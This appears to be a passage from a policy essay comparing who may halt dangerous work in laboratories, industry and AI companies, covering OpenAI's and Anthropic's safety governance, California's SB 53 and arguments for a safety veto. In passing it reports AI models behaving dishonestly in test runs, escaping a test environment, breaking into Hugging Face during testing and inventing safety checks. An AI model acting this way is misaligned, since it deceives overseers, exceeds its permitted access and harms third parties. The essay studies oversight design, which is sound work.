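Ohio State's policy provides for a "stop work" order, but only late in a long procedure. Suppose a colleague reports that a laboratory keeps handling infectious cultures outside a safety cabinet. The head of the department usually looks into it first, and must report to the compliance office within 24 hours in an emergency or within a week otherwise. If that does not settle the matter, the compliance office investigates with the biosafety officer and the chairs of any committees involved. They then send the laboratory a memo listing the required corrections. The biosafety officer issues a stop-work order only if the principal investigator fails to comply fully, and does so in cooperation with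 the compliance office and the chairs. The university may also lock the investigator out of the laboratory and consider withdrawing research funds.

This procedure is for a researcher who has ignored a warning, and it would be far too slow for a spill. The policy requires that emergencies "must be dealt with immediately", but it does not name anyone who may order the work to stop at once.

The investigator can appeal twice. The relevant committees hear the first appeal, and the Vice President for Research decides whether they acted properly. An investigator who loses can go to a coordinating committee, which collects the views of recognised experts and passes them to the same vice president for a final decision. The experts may improve that decision, but the vice president has already ruled on the case once and probably wants the university's research to prosper. The policy does not specify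 whether work stays stopped during an appeal.

At Colorado State, the committee may temporarily suspend any activity that it judges to pose "a significant danger to health or safety". This threshold is lower than the one on an offshore rig because the danger need not be immediate. The policy limits the power to "defined circumstances" but does not define them. The biosafety officer, who has a permanent vote on the committee, can argue for a suspension but cannot impose one.

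Relying on a committee is awkward in an emergency because someone has to convene it. Under its charter (Tennessee Tech, 2026), another university's committee reviews and advises on "non-emergency" violations and enforcement, which suggests that someone else deals with emergencies.

None of the four policies lets the biosafety officer halt an experiment alone. UMass Dartmouth's comes closest to giving one person that power, because it authorises the committee's chair to "suspend or terminate research" and does not require a vote first. A biosafety officer who found a dangerous experiment could phone the chair, who could stop it within minutes if they answered and agreed. The chair may feel some pressure, since the post lasts one year and a senior administrator, the Institutional Official, normally chooses who holds it.

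At UMass Dartmouth, the official who appoints and can remove members of the biosafety committee (IBC) can also suspend or terminate research, but "cannot approve research that the IBC has not approved". The committee therefore has a veto over new projects, although its independence depends heavily on that official. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for launches. Executives could still cancel a model that the safety team had approved, but they could not release one that it had rejected. The safety team's independence would also depend heavily on who could remove its members.

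## What company rules and the law give AI safety teams

Executives at the largest AI companies decide whether to release a model, usually after advice from safety staff. Two companies have added a check on this decision. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release the chief executive wants, and Anthropic's policy has required a safety officer to approve launches together with the chief executive. California, New York and the European Union have rules on how developers manage severe risks, and some protect employees who report a danger. None of these rules gives safety staff the power to stop a launch or a training run.

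### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each launch the framework covers, after reading reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI's executives may also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It cannot hold up a launch by not having met yet, whereas a university biosafety committee can hold up many experiments that way.

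OpenAI's executives choose the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI says it aims to mix experience with fresh perspectives. But a member who had just objected to a profitable launch might worry about reappointment, much like the biosafety chair at UMass Dartmouth.

Appendix B has a fast track for a rapidly developing risk of severe harm. The group can process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the executives. Even then, the appendix does not let the chair stop anything alone.

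The framework covers only severe harms, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The tester who found six dishonest runs in 200 would therefore have to connect them to a possible catastrophe. The framework does list deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards. If the model already has High or Critical abilities, a potential response is to require the case for its safeguards to hold up despite that behaviour. The tester could argue on this basis that the group should not recommend the launch yet, but the executives would still decide whether to accept the argument.

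OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A Qualified Person, however, cannot certify a bad batch of tablets even if another company is selling worse ones.

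### A stop rule without a named enforcer

The framework has one rule that stops work. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule does not name anyone who must order the halt or confirm that development may resume.

Astra was the first test of this rule. OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September 2026, but had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The group complains that the framework still had no safeguards for Critical models and that OpenAI was improvising them when it needed them.

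OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it to specify safeguards but not to put them in the framework first. It had announced stronger isolation, monitoring and security for Astra in August. Both readings seem possible, and under Appendix B the executives choose between them, though less visibly than on a rig, where everyone aboard would know who made the decision.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to Astra's hacking abilities and to an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework and in late September was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. In November it published an account of its safeguards from research to release, but the April 2025 framework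 appears to remain the latest version.

### What OpenAI's staff can do themselves

OpenAI's safety staff have more direct power over training than over launches, because on-call teams can pause an activity under the August procedure for highest-priority alerts. Monitoring systems are meant to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the teams then have 30 minutes to investigate, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour.

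OpenAI's monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company is evidently willing to spend a good deal to detect problems during training, but it has not given the same teams a comparable power to pause a launch.

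Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company may limit access to highly sensitive material. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to investigate. A tester could use these rights to find out whether the group had considered a worrying result, but a complaint would not delay the launch while the company investigated it.

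The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team still exists.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can veto a release over the executives' objections, which the Safety Advisory Group cannot do.

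In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made its safety committee independent of management and gave it, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stepped down from the committee in 2024.

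At that point the committee's power came from a decision by OpenAI's board, which could presumably have reversed it. In October 2025, agreements with California and Delaware gave that power a firmer basis. OpenAI wanted to restructure so it could raise money more easily, and their attorneys general agreed not to object if the company met certain conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the committee to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists the same power among Delaware's conditions.

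The committee has broader grounds for stopping a release than a Qualified Person, who checks a batch of medicine against the law and the medicine's authorisation. The committee could halt a model that had passed every test OpenAI set for it. For example, it could decide that six dishonest runs in 200 were too many, even though no company rule set a limit.

Several other conditions support the committee:

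- On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
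- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.
- The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

A California court can hear disputes under the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. No other AI safety body at OpenAI has this kind of outside backing. The protection is incomplete because the last condition requires advance notice of a change but does not expressly require the attorney general's consent.

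The scope of the approval right is unclear. The committee oversees practices in "model development and deployment", so the right might cover a training run as well as a launch. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions count as matters of safety and security, and has asked the company to publish the relevant terms of the contract. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that he thought the deal would give the committee a "pretty active role", including control over safety procedures.

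The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that nobody had pushed back. A request is weaker than the agreement's power to "require" a delay, but a committee with that power may seldom need to do more than ask.

### Limits on the committee

The committee's members are part-time directors, not safety staff. In 2024 they were Kolter, a retired general, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI planned to have company leaders brief them on tests of major models and to have representatives of the safety and security teams meet with them regularly. The committee therefore depends heavily on what people inside the company choose to tell it. A tester might persuade a member to look into a model but cannot require the committee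 to vote.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to oversee the company. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit's board may be partly to blame for not asking for more.

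The two boards also overlap. When Not For Private Gain published its report, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. They must oversee decisions that they or their fellow directors may have helped make. The rule that only the mission counts should reduce this conflict, but it would be hard to prove that a director had privately considered revenue. The group also noted that two new directors of both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

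The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed a second outsider, Paul Christiano, to its board and the committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to satisfy California's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

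In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A board member with these views is unlikely to approve every launch automatically, but may not be able to halt a release alone.

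A power to halt releases would not have stopped the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, because they were still being tested inside the company. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee's approval right might have helped, but it is not publicly known whether that right covers such tests or whether anyone told the committee in time.

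### Anthropic's two approvals

Other developers have also promised to hold back dangerous models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared features. These conditions commit the company to stop if dangerous abilities emerge before it is ready for them, but they do not necessarily give any employee the right to order the halt.

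Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has come closest to giving an employee that right. The May 2025 version assigned a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant training and deployment decisions. When a model might have reached a dangerous level of ability, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the evidence was good enough to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

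If both had to agree, the officer could block a launch by withholding approval. The policy did not cover disagreements between them, so the board would presumably have to settle them or appoint a different officer. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and one of its senior executives. Someone in that position can probably say no to the chief executive more easily than a junior tester can, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

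Testers had an advisory role. They could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer could go to the board. The company did not need the trust's approval for individual releases, although the trust could eventually change the directors if it disliked how the company handled releases.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened its promise to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready. An officer who wanted to refuse a launch would probably now find it harder to argue that the policy required the refusal.

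### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the company's response once a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. Senior figures, including a co-founder and the chief operating officer, have led the two councils. Requiring the councils' approval creates something like a hold point, but ordinary testers still had to persuade someone more senior to act, and the framework did not specify whether other executives could overrule the councils.

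Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, leaves the decision to deploy a model to executive officers or their delegates. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Employees may report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

Microsoft has also had a say in some of OpenAI's launches through the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up to approve either company's plans to deploy models above a certain level of ability, such as GPT-4. People from another company can resist pressure from the developer's executives more easily than its own staff can. But Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, so it also gains when they launch on time. Appendix B leaves the board out of its account of who decides at OpenAI, and it is unclear how much authority the board still has.

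Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 puts a leadership team in charge of releases. After reviewers assess the remaining risk, the team can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Under the framework, the reviewers' findings are advisory.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 planned to assign "risk owners" to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They would be responsible for reducing those risks, but the framework did not give them an express right to refuse a launch. A risk owner without that right could end up with the blame for a bad release and no means of preventing it, much as the United Steelworkers fear for industrial workers.

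### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework must describe how the company's internal governance ensures that the company follows it. The company may design that governance itself, so it can comply while leaving every launch decision to the chief executive.

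The act also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports made through it.

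These rules protect an employee who reports a danger, but do not expressly protect one who stops work because of it. A tester who paused a training run without permission might have to persuade a court that the company punished them for the report rather than the pause. The offshore rule, by contrast, protects stopping work. The California threshold is also high, since a catastrophic risk generally involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Six dishonest runs in simulated office tasks would be hard to describe as a specific danger on that scale.

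SB 53 could still support a stop-work rule if a company chose to write one. A developer might promise in its framework that no model would launch without the head of safety's signature. If the executives ignored that promise, they would risk a penalty of up to $1 million. They could amend the framework first, but would have to publish the change and justify it. This would be weaker than the EU's law on medicines, which makes the signature compulsory, but stronger than a purely internal policy.

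OpenAI has not written such a promise into its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. For more detail on who decides, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer document omits important commitments, including the halt at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging safeguards. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the older one covers practices that may go beyond the law. It is therefore uncertain whether breaching Appendix B would also breach SB 53.

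### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini reported that OpenAI's framework sets three risk tiers for each of four categories of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after adopting the framework, but had published no tiers for any of them.

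OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project objected that this framework lacks an assessment of loss of control. That omission mattered more after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July.

The wording of OpenAI's framework gives the company some defence. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. OpenAI could perhaps justify leaving out a tier for manipulation, where it considers pre-release tests less useful, but publishing no tier in any category for three releases in a row would be harder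 to justify.

The Midas Project had earlier alleged a violation of SB 53 over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The fine may do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could harm it more.

If someone had been required to certify each launch against the framework, as a Qualified Person certifies each batch of medicine, they would have had to deal with the missing tiers before release.

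### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and to report serious incidents. It does not give anyone inside the company authority over releases, and it has no employee protections comparable to California's.

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, fills part of the gap. It protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tester might rely on it when refusing to help prepare a dangerous model for launch. Much like the older right to refuse in industry, it does not stop colleagues from carrying on with the work.

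Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models, and give the people they put in charge enough resources. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for this oversight in the EU.

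The code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to give the people who assess risk enough independence. Under the code, a healthy safety culture also includes not retaliating against workers who report risks to the authorities. US nuclear rules require similar independence for quality staff, but neither the code nor those rules give such staff a general power to halt work.

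The code bars signatories from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but each company judges for itself whether the risks are unacceptable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but safety staff can at most supply the evidence for doing so.

### The six questions compared

An AI tester who finds a problem is in a weaker position than a rig worker or a Qualified Person on nearly every question in the table. The tester's position is closer to a biosafety officer's. OpenAI's board committee has the strongest power to delay a release at an AI company, but its members do not carry out the tests.

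| Question | Industry | Laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Every worker offshore and at Energy Department sites; safety representatives in Norway and Sweden; quality staff for parts and medicines | Radiation safety officers; biosafety committees, or sometimes their chairs | Mostly executives; OpenAI's board committee for releases; OpenAI's on-call teams after a training alert |
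| What triggers the halt? | Usually imminent danger for a task, or a failed requirement for a product | Unsafe operations, missing approval or, at Ohio State, ignored corrections | Usually dangerous abilities without sufficient safeguards; OpenAI's committee can act below the company's thresholds |
| What stops? | A task, a part or a batch | Radiation work or a research project | Usually the launch, and sometimes training |
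| Who must obey? | Everyone told to stop offshore; the manufacturer of an uncertified medicine | The hospital's staff or the researchers | The company's staff, mostly under its own policy; OpenAI also under agreements with two states |
| Who may restart or overrule? | The company's appointee offshore; an inspectorate in Norway and Sweden; quality staff for medicines | Often unstated; a vice president hears final appeals at Ohio State | Executives can reject safety staff's advice; OpenAI's board can reverse the executives |
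| What protects the person who stops it? | Bans on reprisals offshore and at Energy Department sites; no specific protection for Qualified Persons | A hospital must amend its licence to change its radiation safety officer; NIH's rules give biosafety officers no similar security | Company policies and some laws protect reporting; New York law may protect a refusal to take part |

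## Arguments for and against giving safety staff a veto

An AI company that would pay for only part of the damage from a harmful release has a reason to launch sooner than everyone else would like. A veto could correct this by letting safety staff block launches that suit the company but not the public. But a safety officer who loses nothing from a delay has the opposite bias, and may hold back models that are safe to release. Theory can show when each bias matters, but not how large it is at a real company.

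### The cost of one delay

Suppose a tester suspects that a model has a defect that a month of extra work would remove. The delay costs c. The defect exists with probability p and causes a loss L if the company launches without the extra work. The company bears a share b of that loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public bears the rest.

The delay prevents an expected loss of pL. Society as a whole gains from it when pL is greater than c, which means p is greater than c/L. The company counts only its own share, b, of the loss, so it gains only when p is greater than c/(bL).

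With c = $20 million, L = $1 billion and b = 0.2, the two thresholds are 2% and 10%. If p is 5%, the delay costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so it is worthwhile. But the company would bear only $10 million of that expected loss, so it does better to launch. Someone with a veto who counted the whole loss would stop this launch. Below 2% the launch should go ahead, and above 10% the company would choose to delay anyway, so the veto is useful only in between.

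If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, the gap would close, and stricter liability could replace the veto. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the company was worth $100 billion, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost (b = 0.1). This argument for a veto is therefore strongest for the largest harms.

The gap also shrinks if other people lose from the delay. If customers lost another $30 million by waiting for the model, society's threshold would rise to 5%. If they lost $80 million, it would reach 10%, and the company's choice would be right for society as a whole. If the extra work had only a 50% chance of removing the defect, both thresholds would double.

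In a real dispute, people would rarely agree on p, the chance of serious harm. A tester who saw six dishonest runs in 200 might put it at 8%, while an executive put it at 1%. They could disagree about the launch even if they cared equally about the public, and whether the tester had a veto would determine whose estimate was used.

### Stopping too often

A safety officer who bears none of the cost of a delay, but would be blamed for a disaster, has a reason to delay whenever the chance of a disaster is above zero. If a $20 million delay would prevent a $1 billion disaster that has a 0.5% chance of happening, it prevents an expected loss of only $5 million, and ten such delays would waste $150 million.

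If the officer bears the same share of the cost of a delay, c, as of L, their threshold is the same as society's, even if that share is tiny. For example, a company could count needless delays as well as missed defects in the officer's annual review. This would be hard to do fairly, because nobody can be sure afterwards that a delay was needless. Many officers may also already worry more about causing a delay than about a disaster that may never come, because colleagues who missed a launch date would complain at once.

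Even reviewers with perfect incentives would make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations where two people must both approve a project with those where either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

Suppose an executive and the head of safety each approve 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the executive decides alone, the company releases those same percentages. If the safety head must also approve, it releases 81% of safe models and 9% of dangerous ones. If approval from either is enough, it releases 99% of safe models and 51% of dangerous ones.

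The value of the second approval depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, it blocks about one more dangerous model and eight to nine more safe ones. By Sah and Stiglitz's formula, it is then worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about eight times as much harm as a safe release does good. This condition may be easier to meet for AI than for ordinary investments, since a refusal usually delays a safe model by weeks rather than cancelling it, so only a few weeks of its benefits are lost.

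The assumption that reviewers make independent mistakes is doubtful, though, because executives and the safety head would read the same test results, and a model that looked safe to one would probably look safe to the other. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that reviewers tell each other only their verdicts. In a company they can discuss the evidence, so an adviser whom the executives take seriously might prevent nearly as many bad launches as someone with a veto.

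### A veto that nobody has to use

A veto may also change what people propose. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who chooses between two assets and a risk manager who may refuse the choice. The trader prefers the riskier asset because they share in its gains but not its losses. But when public information favours the safer asset, the trader may choose it, because a risk manager with no stake in the gamble is less likely to approve the riskier one. An AI team that expected a refusal might similarly test earlier and fix more problems.

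The trader will risk a refusal if the possible reward is large enough. In a simple case, the risk manager earns the same from either asset and approves each with a probability proportional to its chance of success. If the public information is right 70% of the time, the trader chooses the safer asset unless the riskier one would pay them more than about 5.4 times as much. If the information is right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 2.25 times.

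This is a bad sign for AI, because tests of a model's behaviour often give weak evidence and a flagship launch can be worth a great deal to the people who built the model. They might reasonably submit a doubtful model in the hope that it will be approved.

The veto is also less effective in the model if the risk manager's pay depends on large gains, or if the trader can offer favours for approval, such as a better job. A safety head who owned company shares and hoped to run a product team would have both conflicts of interest. Paying them a fixed salary would remove only the first.

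A chief executive might also want a separate reviewer for commercial reasons. *Why Risk Managers?*, a theoretical paper on banks, argues that it is hard to reward one employee both for choosing the right investment and for working hard on it. It therefore favours having a risk manager approve investments and someone else work on them. But it finds that a chief executive may ignore a cautious risk manager. A reviewer with a veto would be harder to ignore, though the chief executive might still replace them.

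### Who answers for the decision

Some people object to a veto because they think executives should be responsible for the risks they accept. If the safety head had to sign for each launch, the chief executive could point to the signature after a disaster. Engineers might also check their own work less carefully because someone else was responsible for catching mistakes.

Giving everyone the power to stop a technology can make blame even harder to assign. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on interrupting dangerous technology, gives the example of an escalator's emergency button. Anyone can press it, so it may be impossible to establish later who was responsible for a stop or for the failure to stop.

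An advisory role has its own accountability problem, because executives can say that they consulted the safety team even if they ignored its advice. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system they do not control, and a safety adviser could easily become one.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a veto would concentrate responsibility that is otherwise spread too thinly. Their paper, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, is mainly about military uses of AI. In their toy model, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of n people is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each further person coordinates with the rest. With six people and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises it to 100%, so the model illustrates their argument but doesn't support it.

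Their practical design is more useful than the model. They would limit the veto to triggers set in advance, make it a collective decision, allow appeals and forbid retaliation. A company could also require both the chief executive and the safety head to sign off on a launch and give written reasons, so that each is responsible for their own judgement. The accountability objection is much stronger against a veto held by hundreds of employees than against one held by a named person.

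Executives also cannot fully own a risk that falls on other people. In the example above, the public bears 80% of the loss, regardless of what the chief executive signs.

### Who gets the job

Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, proposed giving the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the testing team a veto over development and deployment. A reader replied that the veto would affect whom OpenAI appointed, because a company that is happy to have a sharp and independent adviser may choose someone more agreeable if the adviser can block its products. The reader thought an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people would be better than one with a veto who spots none.

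Suppose an independent adviser without a veto notices 80% of serious defects and persuades the executives to stop the launch half the time. That adviser prevents 40% of the bad launches. A more agreeable person with a veto, who notices 30% of the defects and blocks the launch every time, prevents only 30%. The veto would be better only if the adviser persuaded the executives less than 37.5% of the time.

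The objection that executives may choose an agreeable person to hold the veto is a good one if the chief executive makes the appointment. It is weaker if someone else appoints the holder or, as with a US hospital's radiation safety officer, must be involved in replacing them. Executives can also choose agreeable advisers, so keeping the role advisory does not guarantee independence.

### One decision-maker or several

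If one executive can approve a launch alone, that person's mistake is enough to release a dangerous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that OpenAI's original arrangement had no veto points, meaning people who could each stop a launch by refusing to approve it. The board could reverse a decision, but only if it knew enough to intervene and felt able to.

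One remedy would be to require the testing team, the advisory group, the executives and the board all to approve a risky launch. With the approval rates used earlier, fewer than 1% of dangerous models would be approved, but only about 66% of safe ones would be. The argument for accepting so many false alarms is that a company can reverse a mistaken delay the following week but may be unable to undo a mistaken launch. This argument is strong if the company is about to release the model's weights, but weaker if it could still withdraw the model after launch.

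A veto also protects against the risk that safety staff's advice never reaches the decision-maker. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls the 1945 petition in which the physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists asked President Truman to give Japan a chance to accept published surrender terms before the United States used atomic weapons. They gave the petition to James Byrnes to pass on, but it never reached the president.

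In an advisory system, the launch can go ahead on schedule even if a safety warning gets lost. If the safety head must sign off, the launch has to wait until someone asks for their view. OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot "filibuster" is meant to prevent this wait. But a safety head with a veto still relies on other people's reports, and may sign because the testing team never passed on a worrying result. They would need direct access to the testers and raw results as well as a veto.

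### If rivals keep going

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, arguing in its new policy that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. More careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

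The cost model can include this argument by assuming that rivals would soon release models with similar defects, so that the delay prevents only a fraction f of the loss. Society's threshold then becomes c/(fL). If f is one half, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. If f is one fifth, it reaches 10%, the same as the company's threshold, and a veto no longer helps. If f is smaller still, a safety officer who ignored competition would block launches that would leave the public better off.

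The value of f depends a lot on the danger. One company's delay may prevent few attacks if many companies are about to release models that can find flaws in software. But a rival's launch does not make a model that sometimes invents its safety checks any less harmful to its users. A month's delay to fix a particular fault is also a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause in development. The competition argument is therefore stronger against long pauses than against a veto used for short delays.

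Companies have some room to slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on OpenAI's pause in August, which Anthropic did not match. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

Developers could also agree to pause together when tests find dangerous abilities, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed coordinated checkpoints for new abilities and evaluators placed inside companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, according to Perez. If every company had to wait at the same checkpoint, f would be close to one and the original argument for delay would apply again.

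If a company abandons a commitment because its rivals have not made it, they may also become less likely to make it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should commit to pausing if Anthropic cannot. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, however, that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' safeguards where they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

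Mowshowitz argues that under the new policy, Anthropic relies on its own judgement that a release's benefits exceed its risks, instead of on fixed barriers. If so, it matters more who makes that judgement. A company that weighs risks and benefits afresh for each release needs someone who can object to how it weighs them, not just someone to check that it follows a rule.

### Backing from outside the company

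A safety officer with a veto works for the company whose launch they can block. Saunders argues that decisions with a risk of disaster should involve people without a conflict of interest. Saunders would exclude people with money at stake, and also those who have spent years building something and making it safe, because they may struggle to think critically about its dangers. By this standard, a safety head who designed a model's safeguards is a poor choice to decide alone whether the safeguards work.

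*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits beyond which a model's risks are intolerable. It points out that food and drug companies are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. An outside limit would make an internal veto easier to use, because the safety officer could point to a standard that the chief executive had not written and could not waive.

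Outsiders make mistakes too, and they usually know less about the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and that Anthropic disputed the need for the order. Having outsiders set the limits and protect the safety officer's job, while the officer decides on particular launches, would avoid some of these blunt restrictions.

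### Bringing stop-work authority to AI

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers should address risks throughout a model's development, not only at launch, and calls for much stronger whistleblower protections. Giving staff the power to halt a training run would go further than these proposals.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how staff might halt training in a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have the training run halted at once by contacting a designated senior colleague, the only other person needed to carry out the pause. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid interacting with the model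 while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

Keeping the training run stopped would require approval from more senior people as time passed. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the decision would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would have the final say, and the technical team would have to present a safety case before training resumed.

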